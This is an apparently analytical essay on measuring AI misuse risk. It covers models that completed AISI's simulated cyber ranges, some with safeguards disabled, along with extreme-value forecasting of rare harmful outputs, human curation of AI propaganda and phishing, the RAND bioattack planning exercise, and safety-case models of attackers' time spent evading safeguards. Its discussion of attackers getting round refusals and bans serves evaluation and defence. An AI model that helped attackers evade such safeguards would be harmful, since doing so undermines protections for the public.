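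AISI has also built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a whole attack instead of solving a single puzzle. The first, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI now estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours, up from 14 in its original report. That report, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An operator with no technical skill could get this improvement by paying for a longer attempt.

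None of those seven models completed the range, and the best attempt got through 22 of the 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the model's average as 22 steps. An attack that stopped there would be of limited use to most criminals, but by the pass@k formula, an attacker with three attempts would have had about a 71% chance of taking over the entire network.

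AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in training. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

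These ranges were easier than many real targets. They had deliberate weaknesses, no defenders watching the network and little defensive software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. By summer 2026 they were also becoming too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the 32-step simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

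AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, took over the range in every completed attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost finished the earlier range, failed every time.

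| Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

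Reporting the average attempt or the best of ten makes little difference for the two Astra models, because retrying adds nothing when a model succeeds every time. (Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model will always succeed, since one with a true success rate of 78% would manage them about one time in twenty.) The choice matters most for tasks that a model completes only some of the time, and those tasks change with every generation of models. "The Last Ones" was one of them in April, and some harder network presumably is now.

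Once a model succeeds reliably, cost is the more useful measure. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest attempt, the one in the headline, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Quoting only that figure would mean picking the best of twelve attempts, and an attacker planning a budget should expect to pay about three times as much. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had also found GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although it assumed the same price per token for both models.

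Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but it still had no person or AI responding to intrusions, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The results therefore don't show whether the models could avoid detection, or what an attacker would lose from a failed attempt if someone were watching.

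In other respects the test may have understated the danger. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could also have improved the results. The test shows what $168 buys, but AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

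### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

Rare successes matter even without an attacker who has a large budget, because a popular model answers billions of requests and an evaluator may test only a few hundred or a few thousand. A harmful answer that never appears in the test may still appear many times after release, even if every user asks only once.

Suppose that each request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. An evaluator who tests 100 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. With 10,000 such requests after release, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

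A few requests are much more likely than the rest to get through a model's safeguards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how dangerous the worst request will be in a sample much larger than the one they tested. They first estimate the probability that the model gives the harmful answer to each test request. This probability is more informative than a pass or fail result, because a failed request that would work one time in a thousand is more worrying than one that would work one time in a billion.

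They then look only at the highest of these probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, deals with how the largest value in a sample grows as the sample does. Under fairly general conditions the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution and convert each probability p into a score:

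score = −log(−log p)

If the assumption holds, the score of the most dangerous request rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release.

A made-up example shows how quickly the risk can grow with the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests works one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the score follows a straight line, it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have an exponent of about 2.67 and work one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 would work about one time in 60. An evaluator who had tested 1,000 requests once each would most likely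 have seen no harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by another model, for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, some much smaller, 72% of forecasts were that close. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the alternative is often a test that produces no harmful responses. Underestimates are the worse error in a safety test, and the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the requests rather than only the most dangerous.

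Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful answer, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model. This takes less compute than generating thousands of answers, but it misses other wordings that would be just as harmful. In a smaller experiment, they generated the answers and checked them for a key term. They correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. All of the models are now old. The largest samples were about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of requests a real product receives.

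The method assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test and only become more numerous, and that people don't adapt their requests to the model's answers. The hacking experiments give a reason to doubt the second assumption, because agents that rewrote their instructions after each failure did better than those that just tried again. A forecast from fixed requests is therefore likely to be too low for an attacker who learns. It can also be wrong by chance, since it depends on only ten values and a small test may contain none of the unusual requests that matter most.

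Evaluators could instead search for the most dangerous request by optimising prompts or retraining the model. Jones and colleagues point out that this can find behaviour too rare for anyone to encounter, and can miss real dangers if the search is in the wrong place. Their forecasts can help testers decide how to search. Testers choosing between many requests from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one would have picked the better option 63% of the time by using the forecasts, against 54% by always making the same choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than a hundred, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

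### The objection that a budget can always be raised

However much an evaluator spends, someone else could spend ten times as much. A critic can therefore argue that the question of what an attacker with a budget could achieve has no definite answer, and that an evaluator who wants an alarming result can just keep spending until they get one.

One reply is to report the score at every budget instead of just one. A reader who thinks $10 is realistic can then look up that result, and one who is worried about a government attacker can look at the largest budgets. Readers can also still compare two models at the same budget, which preserves the main advantage of average scores. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, AISI treats that score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

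Because the pattern is logarithmic, the exact budget matters less than the objection implies. If each doubling of the budget adds four percentage points, misjudging the attacker's budget by a factor of two produces an error of four points, and misjudging it by a factor of ten produces an error of about thirteen. These errors don't make the result arbitrary, though they could matter near a threshold for releasing a model.

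A low fixed budget is still useful for comparing models. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-term comparison. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with the limit, and all six every time without it. If the best models all pass every task, the test can't show which of them is better, so the limit keeps the comparison informative. But AISI states that the limit understates the models' ability, so the same scores should not be used to judge what an attacker could do.

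The other reply is to increase the budget until the score stops rising, as Wei and colleagues recommend. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" this way. Some scores do level off. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because a model can't check medical advice the way it can check whether a program runs. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest some software tasks may not keep benefiting from very large budgets. On the simulated networks, however, scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, and an evaluator may run out of money before they level off.

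A plateau is evidence only about the model with the tools it had. Older models stopped improving partly because they lost track of their work, which software that condenses their notes can help prevent. An evaluator who finds a plateau should try different tools or prompts before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

Irregular has proposed, and AISI has also tested, a stopping rule that doesn't need a plateau. The evaluator divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes and repeats the calculation at different budgets. Suppose one attempt in fifty succeeds with a limit of $2, one in five with a limit of $10, and one in four with a limit of $40. If every attempt uses its full budget, a success costs $100, $50 and $160 respectively. The cost falls at first because very short attempts rarely succeed, then rises because more of the money in long attempts is spent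 on a model that has already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their harder tasks. In the example, an attacker who can start afresh would spend the least per success by abandoning each attempt at around $10 and beginning another, even though a $40 attempt is slightly more likely to succeed.

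## The case for testing people who curate and edit

Attackers can also spend their budget on people. Organised attackers already employ writers and technical specialists, and the Russian effort to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election relied on hundreds of people. An organisation like that would presumably give an AI model to its staff rather than dismiss them and publish whatever the model writes. A writer who asks for ten drafts will throw out the one that argues for the wrong side, correct a minister's name in another and rewrite a dull opening. On this view, a misuse study should test the staff and the model together, because an average of the raw output includes failures that the staff would discard or fix before publication.

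The 2016 example comes from *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that focused its analysis on human-machine teams. The researchers had early access to OpenAI's GPT-3 and tried it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 needed little help to write many short variations on a theme. The researchers relied on a human-machine team to aim messages at particular groups and to change people's minds. The share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the effect came from the writing and how much from the selection.

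CSET concluded that GPT-3 would not replace everyone in a disinformation operation but would help them produce far more. Ben Buchanan, who co-wrote the report, said in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) that the model's real power was scale, because it lets operators try many variants. The people behind DC Weekly, a website in a state-backed campaign that *Generative propaganda* later examined, did use AI to publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

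### The propaganda experiment

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tried to measure what people add to the model. They began with six real articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. They summarized each article's main claim in one sentence, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Several claims were false or debatable.

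GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each topic. Its prompt contained a sentence or two from the original, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as style examples. The researchers discarded only the articles that were too short or too long. They chose full articles over tweets to make the test hard, because language models at the time usually got worse as a text got longer.

In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person first rated their agreement with the claims on four of the six topics without reading anything about them. These answers served as the control data. Each person then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated the claims on those topics. The main measure was the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed, with every topic weighted equally.

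| What people read | Agreed with the claim | Gap to the original | Share of the original's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | −23.0 points | 0% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | | 100% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | −3.9 | 83% |
| GPT-3, without two off-message articles | 45.6% | −1.8 | 92% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% | −1.0 | 96% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts, best of three | 52.7% | +5.3 | 123% |

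The conclusion depends on the assumed attacker, even though the model and the survey stay the same. Someone who looks only at the 43.5% will conclude that GPT-3 was slightly worse than the propagandists. With either of the next two figures, the gap is too small to distinguish from chance, so they would conclude that the model matched the propagandists. With the last figure, they would conclude that it beat them.

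The 45.6% comes from the simplest kind of curation. Somebody read all 18 of the original GPT-3 articles and removed the two in which neither the title nor the text made the intended claim. This raised the average by 2.1 points. Because every topic counts equally, the rise implies that the two scored about 19 points below the other GPT-3 articles on their topics. That is roughly the whole effect of reading a GPT-3 article, so the two had persuaded hardly anyone. In the footbridge example, they would be leaflets that didn't mention the footbridge. The study's best argument for testing curated output is that any employee would have thrown these articles away.

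The edited prompts are harder to interpret. The originals contained typos and grammatical errors, perhaps because the writers weren't native speakers. To imitate a propagandist fluent in English, Goldstein and colleagues corrected the three example articles and replaced the excerpt from the original with their own one-sentence statement of the claim. Average agreement rose from 43.5% to 46.4%. But they then asked people whether they agreed with that same sentence. That gives the articles an advantage unrelated to good English, and the experiment can't show how much of the 2.9-point increase came from each change.

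A related problem was that the researchers' own reading of each article's main point might favour GPT-3. They recognised this, so they also asked people whether the articles were trustworthy and well written. GPT-3 did at least as well as the original propaganda on both questions. The originals set a low standard for trustworthiness, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy.

### An editor or a test audience

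The 52.7% is the most striking result and needs the most care, because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best of the three articles on each topic by looking at which one had persuaded the most people in the survey. An editor wouldn't have that information. The figure represents a propagandist who can test drafts on hundreds of people and publish the most persuasive one. An editor who had to choose by reading might do much worse. Experiments such as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* have tested messages that a person chose by reading.

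The figure is also too high even for the attacker with a test audience, because the researchers chose the winners and scored them with the same answers. As with the footbridge leaflets, part of the winners' lead is luck. If the three articles on a topic were in truth equally persuasive, the highest of their three scores would on average exceed the true value by

inflation = 3 ÷ (2√π) × standard error ≈ 0.85 × standard error

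The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one article's score, and it depends on how many people read the article. The 8,221 respondents read two articles each, for 16,442 readings. Each of the six topics had seven articles: one original, three from the first prompt and three from the edited one. If the researchers spread readers evenly over these 42 articles, each had about 390. With agreement near 46%, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 390), or 2.5 percentage points, and the inflation is about 2.1 points. Averaging over the six topics doesn't remove the inflation, because the error is in the same direction on every topic.

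Choosing the best of three articles raised agreement from 46.4% to 52.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. Luck alone would be expected to produce a gain of 2.1 points, so some of the articles must have been more persuasive than others. When articles differ in this way, the choice depends less on luck and the inflation is smaller than 2.1 points. Subtracting the full 2.1 is therefore a cautious correction, and it leaves agreement at 50.6%, still 3.2 points above the original propaganda.

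That margin depends on the size of the groups. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a statistical summary of earlier studies, lists 4,116 participants for this experiment's comparison of human and AI propaganda. It doesn't break that total down by article, so the groups may have been smaller than an even split implies. With 200 readers per article, the inflation could reach three points. The lead over the original would then be 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Goldstein and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could test this by using half of the readers to pick the winners and the other half to score them.

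The same arithmetic applies to the claim that curated GPT-3 articles were as persuasive as the originals. With about 390 readers per article, the gap of 1.8 points has a margin of error of roughly 2.4 points, so the curated articles could have been anywhere from slightly better than the originals to about four points worse. The data support "no detectable difference" but not the stronger claim "as persuasive".

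Stafford, in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a newsletter review that shares the paper's title, dismisses the best-of-three comparison as meaningless because dropping the articles that tested badly has to raise the average of the rest. That is true, but the dismissal is too harsh. A propagandist who tests drafts will gain something if they really differ, and the 6.3 points suggest that these did. The comparison is still uneven because the originals weren't selected in this way, although human writers could also have tested three articles on each topic and kept the best.

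Stafford also questions the size of all these effects. People who have just read that something is true, and don't care much either way, may agree with it out of politeness or because they have no other information. Their answers a minute later are weak evidence of what they will believe next month. This weakens the finding that propaganda nearly doubled agreement. It matters less for the ranking of human and AI articles, because readers of both answered under the same conditions.

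Summaries tend to omit such qualifications. *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), a policy brief by the same five researchers published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, states that with human-machine teaming the AI articles were on average "just as persuasive or even more persuasive" than the real ones. Its key takeaways attribute this to editing prompts and curating output. A reader would reasonably picture an editor at work, but the "even more persuasive" result required a survey.

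The people in the experiment changed prompts and selected outputs, but they never rewrote a sentence that GPT-3 had produced. Editing the output is probably the first thing a hired writer would do, so the study leaves out much of the work of the team it was meant to represent.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, came closer. They split 101 volunteers into four groups and sent them emails designed to get them to click on a link. Of the volunteers who received ordinary scam emails, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts. The rate was also 54% for emails that AI wrote and sent without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct. With about 25 people in each group, the two-point difference between the AI groups amounts to half a person. The margin of error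 on that difference is around 28 points either way, so the experiment can't rule out that editing helps a lot or hurts a lot. Heiding and colleagues note that in several studies from the previous year, AI emails had needed human help to match the experts' emails.

### Planning teams in the RAND exercise

A team that can spot a model's mistakes should have a bigger advantage over a lone novice in biology than in propaganda, because a single misjudged step can ruin a biological plan. In the early RAND exercise on attack planning, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), groups of three researchers were asked to play attackers in one of four fictional scenarios and write a plan. The recommended mix was a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Each team had seven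 weeks and up to 80 hours per member, or 240 hours in total.

There were 12 main teams, three for each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models, labeled A and B in the report. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four judging the biology and four the operation. They scored the plans separately, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored them again. Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biology and operation scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 for one half and a 1 for the other gets a 3 instead of the 5 that an ordinary average would give, which makes sense for a plan that fails if either half fails.

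| Teams | Plans | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Extra teams with little experience of biology or AI, with a model | 2 | 1.69 |
| Extra team of AI specialists, with model B | 1 | 5.24 |

The eight main teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points less than the four teams without one (p = 0.64). None of the plans counted as satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could help with at the time.

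In this RAND exercise, Mouton and colleagues compared teams that had a model with similar teams doing the same work without one, so they could measure uplift, or how much the model helped. The propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues measured how much people add to a model's output. The RAND comparison is more useful for decisions about releasing a model.

The RAND exercise was far too small to detect a modest effect, however. Its scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.25 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 could matter on a scale where the average plan got about 3.4. The exercise had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true difference was nearly 1.5 points. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the same difference in scores might have been significant with many more participants. Walsh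 also thought that RAND could have learned more by comparing why the plans failed than by comparing their scores.

The teams' notes give some reasons for the poor results. Model A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. Model B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought the checking might have cancelled out the benefit. Another team reported that model B had given it the information it needed, but its plan got 1.98, the lowest score of the 12, which suggests that curation only helps when the curator can recognise a bad answer.

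The three extra teams all worked on the same scenario. Among the teams that had model B for that scenario, the AI specialists scored 5.24, the ordinary team 3.24, and the team with little knowledge of biology or AI 1.25. The top score is not fully comparable with the others, because the specialists started late and only four experts marked their plan, without the discussion that lowered every other plan's score by an average of more than half a point. The specialists' skill with models doesn't seem to explain their success, which Mouton and colleagues attribute mainly to careful reading of the academic literature.

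Who was on a team therefore appears to have mattered much more than whether the team had a model. This supports testing teams, since a study of lone novices would miss the largest source of variation. That variation is also the main practical objection to testing teams. The main teams' scores varied so much that detecting a half-point effect would take about 50 teams with a model and 50 without, which means 300 qualified people and up to 24,000 hours of work to study one generation of models. Mouton and colleagues suggest recruiting more teams and standardising their skills. Standardising would reduce the number of teams required, but the result would then apply to only one kind of team.

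### What newer models change

Both studies tested models that are now old. Goldstein's readers saw articles by a 2020 model, and RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, which the report doesn't name. The RAND result in particular can't be assumed to hold for newer models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, newer models made novices far more accurate on biology problems, and few of the novices had trouble with refusals, which had been the main complaint about model A. Those novices worked alone, though, so their results don't show what a team of specialists would gain.

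In persuasion, newer models have probably reduced the value of the simplest human help. Discarding off-message articles added 2.1 points in 2021 because GPT-3 sometimes missed the point of its instructions. Current models seldom do that with a 300-word article, and they don't need a fluent speaker to edit the examples. Goldstein and colleagues expected improved models to write propaganda at least as persuasive as GPT-3's. The gain from a test audience may last longer, because it depends on some drafts being more persuasive than others, which can be true even when all the drafts are good.

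Summaries of the research give some evidence that newer AI models are more persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), which describes an AI system that carries out such summaries by itself, found AI slightly more persuasive. Its estimate of AI's advantage was 0.07 standard deviations for GPT-3, 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This rise is uncertain evidence of progress because six of the eight GPT-3 estimates come from one paper on vaccination messages, and both Claude estimates come from one paper of a different kind. The differences between models also just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

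An experiment comparing recent models with experts gives better evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change the minds of British volunteers on policy questions in written conversations. The AI moved opinion 8.2 percentage points more than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, they were 4.1 points behind.

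CSET's argument assumed that a skilled person would improve on the model's work. That assumption is no longer safe when the model is more persuasive than the person, because an editor might make a reply worse by shortening it or taking out facts. People still made choices that shaped the replies, however. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to supply plenty of information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments on human audiences. Choosing that strategy was a form of curation, much like that of Goldstein's imagined propagandist, except that people selected a method for every conversation instead of a single article. The 2026 experiment had no group in which a debater could edit the AI's replies before sending them, so it doesn't show whether the two together would have beaten the AI alone.

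## The case for counting the attacker's time, money and persistence

Suppose an AI model gives an amateur a 1 in 1,000 chance of success after a month of work, and a more patient attacker a 1 in 10 chance after two years. The danger depends on both these chances and how many people would put in each amount of time. If 1,000 people try for a month and one person keeps going for two years, the amateurs are the bigger threat, with 1 expected success compared with 0.1 for the patient attacker. If 100 people try for a month and ten keep going for two years, the expected successes are reversed and the patient attackers are the bigger threat.

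A trial that averages results across ordinary volunteers gives the success rate only for the effort they made. A test that seeks the maximum with a large budget shows what somebody could achieve, but not whether anybody would spend that much. Some researchers therefore want to estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time and money, and then how many attackers would spend a given amount of either.

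### From time spent to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) expresses this idea as a formula. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper considers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts a project as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

They start with a world in which the AI model doesn't exist. Specialists estimate how the chance of success rises with the time an attacker spends, which gives a "time-cost curve". They also estimate how long attackers would keep going, which gives a "willingness to pay" distribution, with time as the currency. The two combine as follows:

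expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected harm from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for an attempt of length t, and f(t) describes how common attempts of that length are. The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how common each length of attempt is.

The specialists then use tests of the model without safeguards to draw a new curve. If the AI is useful, attackers reach the same chance of success sooner. Safeguards push the curve back again, because an attacker who has to get round refusals and account bans loses time:

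chance after (w + e) with safeguards = chance after w without safeguards

In this equation, w is the time an attacker spends on the project itself and e is the time they spend evading safeguards. An attacker who would reach a 2% chance after ten weeks with an unguarded model reaches it after thirteen if they lose three weeks to safeguards. Uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded model minus the expected harm without any model.

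The evasion time comes from safeguard tests. The developer pays testers to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how many they get and how long it takes. Account bans would constantly interrupt this work, so a separate team measures how long a banned user needs to regain access, and the developer adds that time to the testers' totals. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are better at evading safeguards than the novices they stand in for. This makes the measured times too short and the estimated risk too high, which is safer than underestimating the risk.

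Evasion time can also drop sharply after release if somebody shares a method that defeats the safeguards on every request. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, which used example numbers, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold after such a leak because attackers still had most of their project to do.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Of 100 attempts, 90 last one month and 10 last twelve months. Without AI, the chance of success is 0.1% after one month of work, 0.3% after two, 5% after twelve, 8.8% after 23 and 9% after 24. A month of work with AI achieves as much as two months without it. Safeguards take up half a month of every attacker's time, once.

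| Situation | Expected successes, 90 one-month attempts | Expected successes, 10 twelve-month attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| AI without safeguards | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| AI with safeguards | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

In the last row, an attacker with one month loses half of it to the safeguards. The AI doubles the remaining half, which brings them back to one month's worth of work and a 0.1% chance of success, so the safeguards cancel the whole uplift. An attacker with twelve months has eleven and a half left, which the AI turns into 23 months' worth of work, and their chance drops only from 9% to 8.8%. Overall, the safeguards remove about a third of the uplift, nearly all of it from the attackers who were least likely to succeed.

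The result depends heavily on safeguards delaying attackers only once. If attackers instead lost half of every month to evading them, the persistent ones would have six months left, which the AI would double to the equivalent of twelve. Total expected successes would return to 0.59, so the safeguards would have cancelled all of the uplift. A developer therefore needs to know how long the hundredth harmful request takes as well as the first, which is why Clymer and colleagues treat evasion time as accumulating with the number of requests. Bans and quick repairs to the safeguards matter mainly because they force attackers to keep spending time on evasion.

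An ordinary trial would be unlikely to detect any of this. If it had 77 people in each group, like the Active Site laboratory trial, and the same mix of brief and persistent attempts, the expected number of successes would be about 0.45 without AI and 0.9 with it. The most likely result in the control group would be no successes. A test of only the twelve-month attackers would find a rise from 5% to 9%, which is easier to detect, but it wouldn't measure AI's effect on the 90 people who give up after a month.

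Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and admit that some are false, but they think a developer can adjust each one to err on the side of caution. For example, they assume that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes. The model keeps the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out people who would never have tried without AI. It also keeps the length of each attempt fixed, although people who are making progress may be slower to give up. The Active Site trial suggests that AI could make people either more or less persistent, since participants with AI got further on most tasks but became less convinced that it was helping them. The model also suits slow projects better than quick ones. If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, an attacker may finish before the developer notices that the safeguards have failed.

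### Where the costs fall in a cyberattack

Attackers need money and skill as well as time. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to take a lot of time, money or skill. They compare their method to measuring inflation. Economists track the price of a fixed basket of goods, and evaluators could similarly track the cost of a basket of typical attacks.

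"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settles on seven types of attack. For each type, it looks for bottlenecks, the stages that take up a large share of an attacker's resources, and tests AI on those. It proposes measuring how long the AI takes compared with a person, how reliably it succeeds, how much skill its user needs, and whether it can repeat the work against many targets. The results would feed into a "cost differential score" for each model.

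Ten security specialists at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. For each of seven stages, they estimated the days of work and direct expenses that a Google expert of middling skill would need without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days to money at $500,000 a year and counted any stage that took at least 10% of an attack's total as a bottleneck. Preparing the malicious software was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%.

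These shares limit how much AI can save at any one stage. If AI prepared the malicious software for free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before, and a fixed budget would pay for about 1.6 attacks instead of one. To make attacks ten times cheaper, AI would have to do the five most expensive stages for free or greatly reduce the cost of all seven. A high score on one kind of hacking task is therefore weak evidence that attacks have become much cheaper, even if that task used to be the hardest part.

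The dollar figures are much less reliable than the ranking of stages. At most two people estimated each attack's costs, and a single case could dominate an average. The final stage, in which attackers do what they broke in to do, cost $525,000 on average with the 2020 SolarWinds attack included and $16,500 without it. Many criminals also earn far less than $500,000 a year, so the estimates in days are more useful for them. Rodriguez and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a now outdated model, solved 11 of 50 challenges in their tests, but someone would still have to work out how many days that saves an attacker.

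Savings also matter less if they come at a stage that wasn't holding attackers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. Heiding and colleagues had found that AI could write such emails as well as experts. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. An industry group that counts attacks recorded a sudden drop that spring and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck, but they acknowledge that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the new tools.

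Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that risk depends on how often attackers use a capability and how much damage they do with it, and that a test score covers only part of the first question. They put 100 realistic technical questions to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now outdated. The models answered at least 90% of the questions and gave correct answers to between a third and just over half. Despite these scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, because the models mostly helped people who already had technical knowledge do familiar things a little faster.

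That rating applied to chat assistants in early 2025 and was soon out of date. By December, other researchers could cite real cyberattacks in which AI had meaningfully helped attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had anticipated this problem. They discuss the counterargument that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities criminals will adopt. They answer that researchers can't build defences against everything and have to set priorities. That need is a reason to estimate adoption, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate.

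### Guesses about rare people

Critics can object that this approach relies on guesses about people whom researchers almost never observe. In the worked example, increasing the number of attempts that last a year from 10 in 100 to 20 in 100 raises expected successes without AI from 0.59 to 1.08, nearly as large an increase as the AI produced. An evaluator who is wrong about the number of persistent attackers can therefore be about as far off as one who ignores the AI. The relative effect changes less, since AI without safeguards still roughly doubles expected successes, but a government deciding how much to spend on protection needs the absolute number.

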